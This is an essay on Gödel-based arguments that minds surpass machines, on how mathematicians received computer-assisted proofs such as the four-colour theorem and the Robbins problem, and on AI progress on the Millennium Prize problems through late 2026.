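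Penrose then reasoned that if brains, which are physical objects, do something that no computer could even simulate, some physical process in them must be non-computable. He found no such process in existing physics, so he expected it in a future theory that would unite quantum physics with the physics of larger objects. He admitted that nobody had discovered this theory yet. He suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, sums up both books as arguing that building an artificial mind requires new physics.

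Few of the reviewers accepted this part of Penrose's argument. Feferman called the hoped-for science of consciousness a mirage. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, saw no reason why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation should. The physics is also only as well supported as the claim that mathematicians do something non-computable, which Penrose based mainly on Gödel's theorem.

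### Fallible machines

Alan Turing replied to this kind of argument in 1950, before Lucas wrote. He granted that every machine fails on some question, but argued that people give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all machines at once. Lucas had a fair answer to the second point. The mechanist claims that one particular machine is equivalent to a mind, so a person only has to outdo that machine to refute the claim.

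Turing's point about mistakes is harder to dismiss, because Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. A program that sometimes asserts a falsehood and later withdraws it, as mathematicians do, may not correspond to a consistent system, and in that case the theorem does not prevent it from asserting its own G. Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be machines of this kind.

Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people give something up when they notice a contradiction. He therefore thought that their inconsistencies were more like a machine's occasional breakdowns than its normal operation. Penrose similarly held that mathematicians' errors are correctable and that there is an ideal standard by which to correct them. He conceded that it might seem reasonable to suppose that mathematicians are entirely computational while the ideal they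 strive for is not, but he objected that this would not explain how they get as close to the ideal as they do.

Perhaps this is because they check one another's work and learn from mistakes, which a program can also do. Still, Chalmers preferred not to base the case against Penrose on human error. If error were the only flaw in Penrose's argument, people would have to be unreliable to see that Gödel sentences are true, which Chalmers found implausible. He was willing to accept that people's underlying mathematical competence is sound and to look for the flaw elsewhere.

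### Seeing that the sentence is true

Putnam published what became the central reply in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared in print. A person who works through Gödel's proof learns that if F is consistent, G is true. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent. But F can prove the same conditional statement, so the person has an advantage over the machine only if they can know that F is consistent in some way a machine could not.

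Most mathematicians are sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so they accept its Gödel sentence, G, and can easily overlook that they are assuming consistency. A computer can prove G if it works in a stronger system. Lean's logic, for instance, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and therefore that G is true. If Lean's logic is itself consistent, it cannot prove that it is. People cannot prove this from the same axioms either, so their confidence in it rests on something else.

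Premise 4 is a strong assumption, as a less familiar system shows. Let F be Peano arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can verify a counterexample by calculation, so F is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. F's Gödel sentence is therefore true exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is. In 1961 nobody could see whether the Gödel sentence was true, although F is far simpler than any plausible model of a human brain.

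Lucas replied that the mechanist must supply the missing knowledge, by saying whether the machine proposed as a model of the mind would affirm its own Gödel sentence. A machine that would affirm it is inconsistent, he argued, and so cannot be a model of a mind. If the machine would not affirm it, then there is something the machine cannot prove, so it must be consistent, and a person can conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas thought a mechanist who did not know which case applied should find out.

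This is ingenious, but the person now has information that the machine has not received. If someone also tells the machine that F does not prove G, it can draw the same conclusion. Chalmers makes the general point that F can learn from outside that it is consistent without contradiction, because the theorem limits only what F can establish from its own resources. Lucas would say that an extra premise makes it a different machine, but in that sense a person who has just learned something from a mechanist is also a different person. A computer can also take in new information without any change to its program.

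Paul Benacerraf approached the problem from the mechanist's side in 1967. In Lucas's account, Benacerraf's mechanist presents a black box but will not say what program it runs. Lucas thought this made the claim that people are machines meaningless. It seems, though, that one can have good reason to believe a lock has a combination without knowing the combination. On this view, people may still be machines, and Gödel's theorem shows at most that if they are consistent machines, they cannot both identify their own program and prove that it is consistent.

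I. J. Good and Judson Webb raised another objection. If Lucas could prove that he can always find a truth that a given machine cannot prove, someone could program the steps of his proof into a machine, which could then do the same. Lucas accepted that finding any one such truth is mechanical, but claimed that a person can "get the hang of" the method and rationally trust it to work every time, without any proof. To keep adding Gödel sentences for ever, though, one has to describe longer and longer infinite sequences of them, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene had shown that no program can name all the stages. Douglas Hofstadter thought that people would run out of names too. Lucas rightly objected that this assumes what the mechanist has to prove, but he did not show that people could go on indefinitely.

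### Can mathematicians know that they are sound?

Showing that people do not use an algorithm they can know to be sound was not enough for Penrose, because they might be using a sound one without being able to recognize it as sound. He argued that this was far-fetched because an algorithm for mathematics would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians do not rely on axioms or rules they find dubious. He concluded that they would be able to see that theirs were sound.

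Chalmers found this one of the less convincing parts of the book. The system might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. A result in logic guarantees that some set of axioms and rules would give the same output, but the rules could be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. In 1995 he gave neural networks as an example of programs that do not break down into axioms and rules, and most AI systems are now neural networks. The developers of a language model can inspect every number in it but still cannot say which mathematical statements it would get wrong.

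Penrose replied that one could examine the process that built the machine. He argued that natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our ancestors had no use for it, and that engineers who produced one by training would know the training procedure. In *Shadows of the Mind* he argued that knowing the procedure would be enough to construct the system's axioms. But someone can know every step of a procedure without knowing that it leads only to truths. Natural selection might also have favoured a general ability to reason that turned out to be useful in mathematics. Penrose accepted that it had favoured a general ability to understand, but held that understanding is not computational, which was the point he had to prove.

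Chalmers found another argument in the book more interesting and said that most commentators had missed it. Suppose a mathematician assumes that some system F captures all her powers of proof. She trusts her own reasoning, so on this assumption F is sound, and so is the larger system made up of F plus the assumption. She concludes that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But that system cannot prove the sentence, although it was supposed to include everything she could work out on the assumption. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so F does not capture all her powers of proof.

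Chalmers traced the problem to the reasoner's trust in herself, using an idea from Daryl McCullough, who had also reviewed the book in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (1995). If she believes the sentence "I do not believe this sentence," she believes something false. So if her beliefs are sound, she does not believe it, and it is true. If she is certain that her beliefs are sound, she can follow these steps and conclude that the sentence is true. But then she believes it, and she has contradicted herself. The argument doesn't assume that she is a computer, so Chalmers concluded that she must give up her certainty that she is sound.

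Penrose answered that trusting one's own judgment is harmless if the trust covers only claims that some computation never stops. "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a claim, so his argument does not have to deal with it. He described an imaginary being that asserts that a computation never stops exactly when this is true, and that can consistently believe it is always right about such claims. This removes the paradox, but the being is not a computer, and the example does not show that human mathematicians resemble it. Mathematicians would need to be certain that their methods never lead them to a false claim of this kind. Gottlob Frege built a theory of sets on axioms that seemed evident to him but turned out to be inconsistent. Penrose counts this as a correctable error, and mathematicians did correct it, but only after somebody had found the contradiction.

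Critics of the argument from Gödel's theorem could still be sceptical of AI. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and agreed with Penrose that machines cannot share the understanding on which mathematicians depend. His reason was that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, for which he saw no general rules. He thought it ridiculous to suppose that they search mechanically through all possible proofs. He did not think that Gödel's theorem added anything to this case.

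### Minds and open problems

Popular versions of the argument tend to turn it into a forecast about what computers will achieve, as in the South China Morning Post's *Why computers will never rule*. That article also misstates the theorem as proof that not even basic arithmetic can be made absolutely consistent. Gödel proved that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

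Whether minds are machines has little bearing on whether a machine can settle a particular open problem. Even if Lucas was right that they are not, a computer might still prove every theorem that mathematicians will ever publish and fail only on sentences such as its own G. And if people are machines, some problems could still be too hard for both people and computers. Gödel evidently saw no conflict, because five years after his lecture he wrote to von Neumann about machines that might settle yes-or-no questions in place of mathematicians.

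A Lean proof of a famous conjecture is a derivation within a formal system, and the incompleteness theorem concerns statements that have no such derivation. AlphaProof counts a problem as solved only when Lean accepts the proof, so everything it proves is a theorem of Lean's logic, as Lucas's first premise requires. If that logic is consistent, AlphaProof will never prove Lean's Gödel sentence, but it could in principle prove anything in number theory or geometry that follows from the same axioms.

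Until someone finds a proof, nobody can be sure that one exists. The Riemann hypothesis, which now has a Lean proof, and Goldbach's conjecture are each equivalent to a claim that a certain computation never stops. If the Riemann hypothesis had been false, a long enough calculation would have shown it. Incompleteness could have put it out of reach only if it had been true but unprovable from the accepted axioms. In that case, mathematicians working from those axioms would have failed too. They might have found a convincing new axiom, but they could then have added it to a program in a few lines.

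Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. But Feferman points out that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems, and that all the mathematics used in science seems to need nothing essentially stronger than Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

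### What the argument predicted

Lucas wrote that the issue was "one of principle, not of practice", and his argument contains no prediction about what computers would achieve in practice. A computer could solve a Millennium Prize problem without affecting his claim. The argument's only definite consequence for machines is that no consistent machine will prove its own Gödel sentence. That is a theorem, so no event could count against it. Lucas also allowed that engineers might build something complex enough to answer the Gödel question, but he added that it would then not be a machine in the relevant sense.

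Penrose expected people and computers to behave differently. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had objected that they need not, since everything a person says in a lifetime is finite and some program could therefore reproduce it. Penrose replied that a stored list of answers would have to be impossibly large to cope with every follow-up question. He was right about stored lists, but his argument does not apply to language models, because they generate replies to questions nobody has asked before.

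In the same reply, Penrose wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding conversation he had written for a robot mathematician in *Shadows of the Mind*. He was wrong. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) observes that current models can discuss Gödel's theorem, and themselves, better than most people. The models gained this capacity for self-reference as a by-product of training on everything else, without anyone having to build it in. Aaronson rejects Penrose's claim that Gödel's theorem means AI could never work, and says that most experts do too. Penrose also expected that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose a machine without understanding, at least in most cases. This is much harder to refute, because a sceptic can always call for more questions.

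His recent comments are mostly about consciousness. The French article *Un article de Google DeepMind soutient que les LLM ne seront jamais conscients* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that Gödel's theorem destroys the most important myth about AI, and that AI will never be conscious. In another interview, according to notes on TubeGraph, he said that intelligence requires consciousness and proposed the term "artificial cleverness" for current systems. He compared them with mathematics students who can repeat what they have learned without understanding it. The comparison does not fit systems that prove new theorems, because they could not have learned those proofs beforehand.

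Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms, according to a review in Plus Magazine. The distinction matters more now that computers can do more mathematics. Each new proof by a machine counts against the claim that computers cannot do what mathematicians do, but no proof could count against the claim that they will never be conscious. Aaronson leaves the second claim open, and even allows that Penrose might be right that consciousness depends on exotic physics.

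The most direct evidence against the wider idea that mathematical insight is beyond computation would be a working computer simulation of a mathematician's brain. Evidence from new axioms is more likely. Gödel's own reason for thinking that the mind surpasses machines was that people can keep finding stronger axioms. That reason would be much weaker if a program produced a new axiom for set theory, along with arguments that led mathematicians to accept it. Lucas's argument, however, would apply to the program exactly as before.

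## How did mathematicians judge the first theorems proved by computer?

In July 1976, fifteen years after Lucas's paper, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1852. But nobody could read the whole proof, because part of it was about 1,200 hours of computer calculation.

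### What people did and what the computer did

The strategy came from Alfred Kempe, who published a faulty proof in 1879. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. If some of these needed five colours, at least one of them would have the fewest countries. Kempe looked for configurations, small groups of neighbouring countries, that such a smallest map cannot contain. A country with three neighbours is a simple example. Merging it with one of them gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for it, so the original map needed only four colours after all.

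Mathematicians call a configuration reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem. Kempe's set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. It was unavoidable, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's argument for five neighbours was wrong.

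The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch developed a general method, which Haken named discharging, for proving that a list is unavoidable. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12 on any map where every country has at least five sides. Suppose that on such a map, every five-sided country touches only countries with seven or more sides. Each five-sided country then passes a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours, which reduces its own charge to 0. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six five-sided neighbours to rise above 0, but then two of those would touch each other, which contradicts the assumption. Larger countries start too low to reach 0. So no country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. Every map of this type therefore contains a five-sided country next to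 another five-sided country or a six-sided one.

Appel and Haken needed 487 rules for moving charge and worked through about 10,000 cases by hand, according to Robin Wilson's history of the problem. To test whether a configuration was reducible, the computer went through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it and checked whether each could extend inwards, if necessary after swapping colours. A ring of six countries has 31 essentially different colourings, and a ring of fourteen has 199,291. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports Haken's estimate that a person would need about 3,000 hours for one configuration with a ring of fourteen, and would be less reliable. A later, shorter proof has 137 configurations of that size, which would take one person about 200 working years at Haken's rate.

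Several experts had expected the project to fail. Computer specialists told Haken that his ideas could not be programmed, and he announced in a lecture that he was giving up for the time being. Appel, an experienced programmer in the audience, thought the specialists were talking nonsense. "I don't know of anything involving computers that can't be done," he said. In 1974 Bill Tutte, a leading expert on such problems, wrote that the method seemed extremely unlikely to work.

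These claims about practice were reasonable when people made them. In the 1960s Heesch and a colleague had estimated that the checking might take 50,000 hours, and some rings seemed likely to have eighteen countries. Appel and Haken improved the discharging rules until no ring had more than fourteen. The computer helped with this work, and they recalled that by 1975 their program was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies that were often cleverer than their own. But they did the final version of the discharging by hand, because that was easier than rewriting the program.

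### Polite applause

Haken presented the proof to a packed hall in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, had expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. One mathematician after another was uneasy about the amount of computer time, and Albers suspected that some of them hoped for an error in the printouts. They also hoped for a much shorter proof. One mathematics department head later refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would look for a decent proof now that the credit for being first had gone to a "totally inappropriate" one.

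The doubts about correctness were unfounded. Rumours of a major error spread in the early 1980s, but they probably came from a mistake that Haken corrected in two weeks. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, and they worried most about the part that people had done by hand. They gave up after a week and spent a year producing their own proof, with 633 configurations instead of 1,482 and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. They used a computer for both parts of the proof because they considered it more reliable than a person for such long arguments.

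The complaint that the proof did not explain anything was harder to answer. The mathematician Ian Stewart thought the result looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gave no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer. A Hacker News commenter, jasonhong, quotes a passage in which the geometer William Thurston said the controversy had little to do with doubt and reflected a continuing desire for human understanding. Thurston seems right about the long run, though Albers's report shows that there was real doubt in 1976. Even after helping to simplify the proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

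### Has anyone found a short proof?

Appel and Haken wrote in an article for general readers that somebody, perhaps a bright high school student, might one day find a short proof. They also thought it conceivable that no short proof exists, which would make this a new and interesting type of theorem.

In 1990 the mathematician Paul Halmos predicted that in a hundred years the four-color theorem would be an exercise for first-year graduate students, "provable in a couple pages by means of the appropriate concepts". He predicted the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof was written by people and runs to about 10,000 pages. John D. Cook (2013), who quotes the forecast, doubted that Halmos meant it literally.

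So far, mathematicians have not accepted any short proof. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) gives a much faster method for colouring maps, but its proof still depends on reducible configurations and computer programs. Ding (2026), in *A Constructive Proof of the Four Color Theorem*, offers an argument that builds a map region by region and uses no computer enumeration. Seven months later, John D. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, wrote that there had never been a proof that a person could read to understand why four colours are enough.

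Shortening Appel and Haken's argument is unlikely to produce a two-page proof. In the 1960s E. F. Moore constructed a map that contains no reducible configuration with a ring of eleven countries or fewer. Any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must therefore include one with a ring of at least twelve countries, and such a ring has more than 22,000 colourings. A proof that short would need a new idea, and Halmos's forecast still has 64 years left.

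### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process rather than by checking every logical step. They describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues and, if they find it interesting and believable, writes it up for referees and then for a wider audience. Readers put it into their own words, generalize it and use it in other work. If the result survives all this, the community accepts it.

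One of their examples concerned two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who had announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group proved the American result in another way, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. The trio thought that mathematicians correct errors by checking one another's work rather than by using formal logic.

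De Millo, Lipton and Perlis mainly argued against program verification, the formal proof that software meets its specification. They thought such proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would read them, so the social process by which mathematicians come to trust a proof could never begin. They called fully automatic verification "out of the question", partly because of the lower bounds on proof length that Stockmeyer and others had found. They also predicted that nobody would ever produce a formal derivation for almost all theorems in mathematics. A note on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, credits them with excellent observations but objects that they judged verification by the views of its most naive supporters.

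John McCarthy made the opposite prediction in *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986). He thought making the four-colour proof more elegant, intelligible and convincing would require more use of the computer. He said the goal should be a single run of a program and a proof that the theorem is true if the program outputs yes. He was certain this would become feasible.

Georges Gonthier's *Formal Proof* (2008) describes how he and his colleagues checked the four-color theorem with the proof assistant Coq. They began in 2000 with part of the code from the 1990s proof. After showing that this code met its specification, they still had to ask whether the specification was right, a difficulty De Millo and his colleagues had also raised. Gonthier's team therefore formalized the whole theorem, so that a reader has to judge only the final statement and its definitions. They finished in 2005.

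Gonthier also found a way around the problem of length. The largest configurations have about 20 million cases each, and a formal proof that listed them all would be enormous. Instead, the team proved once that their checking program is correct whenever it reports that a configuration is reducible. After that, Coq only had to run the program, and the proof for each configuration took a few lines. The work also produced some new mathematics, including a way of defining flat maps without drawing them. Gonthier thought the most promising thing about formal proof was that it forces people to understand why a proof works. His own experience supports this up to a point, but his proof still relied on the configurations that Stewart had complained about.

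The next major success came in 2012, when a team led by Gonthier finished formalizing the odd-order theorem in Coq after six years of work. The theorem implies that every finite group with an odd number of elements can be broken down into especially simple pieces. Its original proof, from 1963, fills about 250 pages and uses no computer.

The proof of the Kepler conjecture was a more direct test of the social process of checking proofs. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on extensive computation. After several years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check everything. Hales started a project in 2003 to verify it formally, which he expected to take about 20 years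 of work. He and his collaborators finished in 2014.

De Millo and his colleagues were therefore wrong that formal proof was impractical for serious mathematics. In the Kepler case, a formal proof resolved a doubt that the referees could not. But De Millo's group was right for decades that most mathematicians would not take up formal proof. Even after these successes, He notes, most working mathematicians regarded formalization as "somebody else's business".

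### The Robbins problem

In July 1991 the New York Times published Gina Kolata's article "Computers Still Can't Do Beautiful Mathematics". One of its examples was a computer calculation showing that a party needs at least 28 guests to guarantee that either eight of them all know one another or three are all strangers. The calculation did not show why the answer was 28, and the method did not carry over to other party sizes. Daniel Kleitman of MIT said that people read papers partly to understand how a proof works.

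*In response* (Wos, 1993) reproduces the article with a rebuttal that the newspaper never acknowledged. Larry Wos, who worked on automated theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory, objected that Kolata had overlooked programs that reason in logical steps. He reported that one of them, Otter, had found a much shorter proof than one by the logician Jan Łukasiewicz. But he also wrote that such programs would never replace mathematicians. The algebraist Irving Kaplansky had told him that by about 2060, much of the mathematics then appearing in papers would be within reach of a theorem prover. If Runge's assessment of current AI is correct, this happened more than 30 years earlier than Kaplansky predicted.

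Five years after Kolata's article, Wos's colleague William McCune settled a problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. It concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Here x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x". Robbins proposed three laws. Under two of them, the order and grouping of the terms in a sum make no difference. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

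This third law holds in ordinary logic. The expression n(x + y) means that x and y are both false, and n(x + n(y)) means that x is false and y is true. One or the other holds exactly when x is false, so the negation of the whole is x. Robbins asked whether all the other laws follow from these three. The logician Alfred Tarski worked on the question and gave it to his students, but nobody could answer it.

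Steve Winker, using insights from earlier computer searches, had shown by hand that it was enough to find two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). McCune's program EQP started from Robbins's laws and the assumption that no such pair exists, and looked for a contradiction. At each step it used one equation to replace part of another with something equal. It treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, which avoided a lot of duplication, and it discarded equations that exceeded a set size. In October 1996, after about eight days on one processor, it found a contradiction, with a proof only fifteen lines long. Beeson, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, recalls that nobody noticed until a day later.

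The New York Times reported on its front page that McCune's computer proof of the Robbins conjecture "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". In a mailing list post the same day, *breakthrough in AI*, Burkhead (1996) pointed out that the program had not come up with the conjecture, and that a theorem about Boolean algebra is very different from one in complex analysis. McCune said that finding the proof had not been a matter of "pushing a button" (quoted in Marciszewski, 1997, *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*). He had run the program many times, looking at the output and adjusting the settings until the search behaved well.

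Whether EQP's result was creative depends on whether one judges the proof or the search. Duede (2025), in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, cites the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that a result is creative if it is novel, surprising and valuable. EQP's proof meets that standard. But Duede adds that most philosophers do not count a method as creative if it depends mainly on brute force. EQP did not try every possibility, but McCune chose its limits and settings, and Lighthill had objected to the chess programs of his day on much the same grounds.

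Mathematicians could at least read EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, so the social process still worked even though a machine had found the proof. *The Robbins problem*, a paper on computer proofs and human proofs, fills in the steps in a new notation so that people can understand them. As of 2000, every known proof was based on EQP's, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*.

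Beeson was still cautious several years later. He put the number of theorems first proved by a computer at fewer than 100, and wrote that a 500-page machine proof of a famous open question was "not imminent". His judgment was sound for the programs he knew, and it held for about two decades.

### From "cannot prove" to "does not explain"

By 2016 Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was in favour of using computers to find proofs but found the results unsatisfying. At a meeting described in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *How humanness shapes mathematics*, he said he had been very impressed to learn that computers could find new proofs. But he said that a human mind could not read and check the Kepler proof, and "we want something that humans can understand".

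An extreme example of what he meant appeared the same year. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and a program has checked it, but it doesn't help a reader understand why the limit is there.

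Wiles also expected that computers, if they developed mathematics themselves, would produce proofs without regard to length. Nothing about computers makes this inevitable. In the early 1990s, users could already instruct Otter to look for shorter proofs, and AlphaProof's training rewarded such proofs. A short formal proof can still be hard to understand, so his wider point holds.

The people who complained that the first computer proofs were ugly or explained nothing were mostly not the people who had doubted that computers could produce them. This weakens the charge that sceptics changed their standards once the proofs arrived. Among the earlier doubters, Dreyfus had doubted that digital computers would get far with most of mathematics, and Tutte had doubted that Appel and Haken's method would work. Tutte welcomed the four-colour proof at once and wrote a comic verse in which Haken slays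 a sea monster.

There is also good evidence that mathematicians had always wanted proofs to explain. In 1908 Henri Poincaré compared purely formal reasoning to a legendary machine in Chicago that takes in live pigs and turns out hams and sausages. De Millo and his colleagues quote Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians, who held that checking a proof step by step is not the same as understanding it. Halmos was as dissatisfied with the human-written, 10,000-page classification as with the four-colour proof. I find this the more convincing account of the four-colour controversy, because critics applied the same standard to human work.

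The charge that critics changed their standards after a computer met them fits the Robbins problem better. EQP's proof was short and people could check it, so the usual complaints did not apply. Some critics instead asked whether mathematicians had ever tried their hardest to solve the problem. Beeson replied that Tarski had studied it and that none of the would-be critics had been able to find a proof.

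## What did Alain Connes say in 2000, and what became of the seven problems?

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, announced the seven Millennium Prize problems in Paris on 24 May 2000 and offered a million dollars for each solution. Mathematicians had already tried hard to solve them. The French mathematician Alain Connes, who had helped to choose the problems, complained that people sometimes have "the wrong idea of maths" and think that "it will be overtaken by computers". The seven problems, he said, "are totally inaccessible to computers". David Dickson reported the remark in *Nature*, in the news article "Mathematicians chase the seven million-dollar proofs". By the time The Economist quoted it again in October 2026, in an article that Mint also carried, AI agents had solved one of the seven problems.

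### What Connes was arguing against

Connes chose the problems with Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute, they wanted to record some of the hardest questions of the day and make the public aware that mathematics still had an open frontier. The occasion recalled David Hilbert's presentation of 23 unsolved problems in Paris in 1900. Times Higher Education reported Connes as saying that mathematicians still considered the Riemann hypothesis the most important problem in pure mathematics. He had worked on it himself. In The Independent, he compared such problems to a Mount Everest that nobody has climbed, with "a fantastic view" from the top.

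He was probably arguing against a popular belief rather than with AI researchers. People who think mathematics is calculation, and know that computers calculate faster every year, may well conclude that mathematicians will soon have nothing left to do. The press quoted no reasons for his view, but he was most likely thinking of the sort of computer that had checked cases for the four-colour theorem.

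Such a machine would not get far with most of the list. According to the Riemann hypothesis, infinitely many special points all lie on one line. By 2000, programs had checked more than a billion of these points and found every one on the line, but checking another billion would not have brought a proof any closer. Another problem is about whether the speed of a fluid can become infinite. A program simulates a fluid by dividing it into small cells and time into small steps, and every speed it calculates is finite, so it cannot by itself show that a speed becomes infinite.

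But Connes did not limit his remark to calculating machines. He set no date, and the word "totally" makes it sound like a claim about what is possible in principle.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, made almost the opposite forecast the same year in his essay "Rough structure and classification". He expected a golden age in which computers would help mathematicians with their research. Later in the century, computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform the subject. Gowers illustrated this with an imaginary conversation in which a mathematician tries out a conjecture on a computer. The computer points out a trivial case the mathematician forgot to exclude, then suggests standard methods and examples.

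None of these contributions requires genius, which seems to be the main reason for Gowers's optimism. If much of research consists of trying known ideas on new problems, a program with access to those ideas can do much of the research. Gowers imagined something very like a language model long before anyone could build one, and his forecast came true more than seventy years before its deadline.

### The list in December 2026

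| Problem | What it asks | State in early December 2026 | Who or what solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Is the three-dimensional sphere the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point? | Solved in 2002–03: yes | Grigori Perelman, without AI |
| Navier–Stokes equations | Does a smooth fluid flow always stay smooth? | Solved in September 2026: no | OpenAI's agents, for a fluid with an outside force; then Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with heavy use of AI, for a fluid without one |
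| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line? | Solved in November 2026: yes | Alpöge with Anthropic's model Claude |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | Does the quantum theory exist as exact mathematics, and does its lightest particle have a positive mass? | Existence proved in 2026; mass gap open | An OpenAI model, for existence |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can one tell from a certain function whether an equation has infinitely many fractional solutions? | Open | |
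| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of a shape always come from smaller shapes with polynomial equations? | Open | |
| P versus NP | If a computer can check solutions quickly, can it also find them quickly? | Open | |

Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture without computers. On the surface of a ball, any loop can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but on a doughnut a loop around the hole gets stuck. Henri Poincaré asked in 1904 whether the three-dimensional sphere is the only closed three-dimensional space where every loop shrinks. Perelman showed that it is, using Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a space roughly as heat evens out temperature. Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing this approach. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in 2010, but he declined it. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid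 miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Perelman disliked the institute's decision not to include Hamilton.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity of a fluid changes under pressure, internal friction and any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call blowup. A much simpler equation shows how blowup can happen. If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then after t seconds it equals 1/(1 − t). It is 2 after half a second and 10 after 0.9 seconds, and at one second it no longer has a value.

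The official statement of the problem, by Charles Fefferman, accepts a proof of any one of four claims. Claims A and B are that a flow without an outside force always stays smooth. Claims C and D are that, for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, no well-behaved smooth solution lasts for all time. (A and C are about a fluid that fills infinite space, B and D about one whose motion repeats at regular distances.)

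On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026), the proof is 166 pages long, and about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found it in 88 hours. A less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write a Lean version and check it. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

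In OpenAI's construction, the fluid's speed grows without limit while its kinetic energy stays bounded, which is possible because the fast region can shrink. Kinetic energy is proportional to the fluid's volume times the square of its speed. If the speed doubles while the region halves in width in every direction, the square of the speed is multiplied by 4 and the volume is divided by 8, so the region holds half as much energy as before.

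Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already made progress on blowup with an outside force. They had spent several years on a strategy that the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) summarizes in a post on Mastodon. They start with a flow and add a small, localized ripple. The larger motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until it dominates the flow, and then they add a finer one. If the stages last half a second, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one second. But the force they needed was too rough for Fefferman's version of the problem.

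Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used language models to extend this strategy. They obtained blowup with a smooth force for several fluid equations, including the Euler equations, which leave out internal friction. They released this work, with Lean proofs, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Tao notes that outside events had made them publish far earlier than planned.

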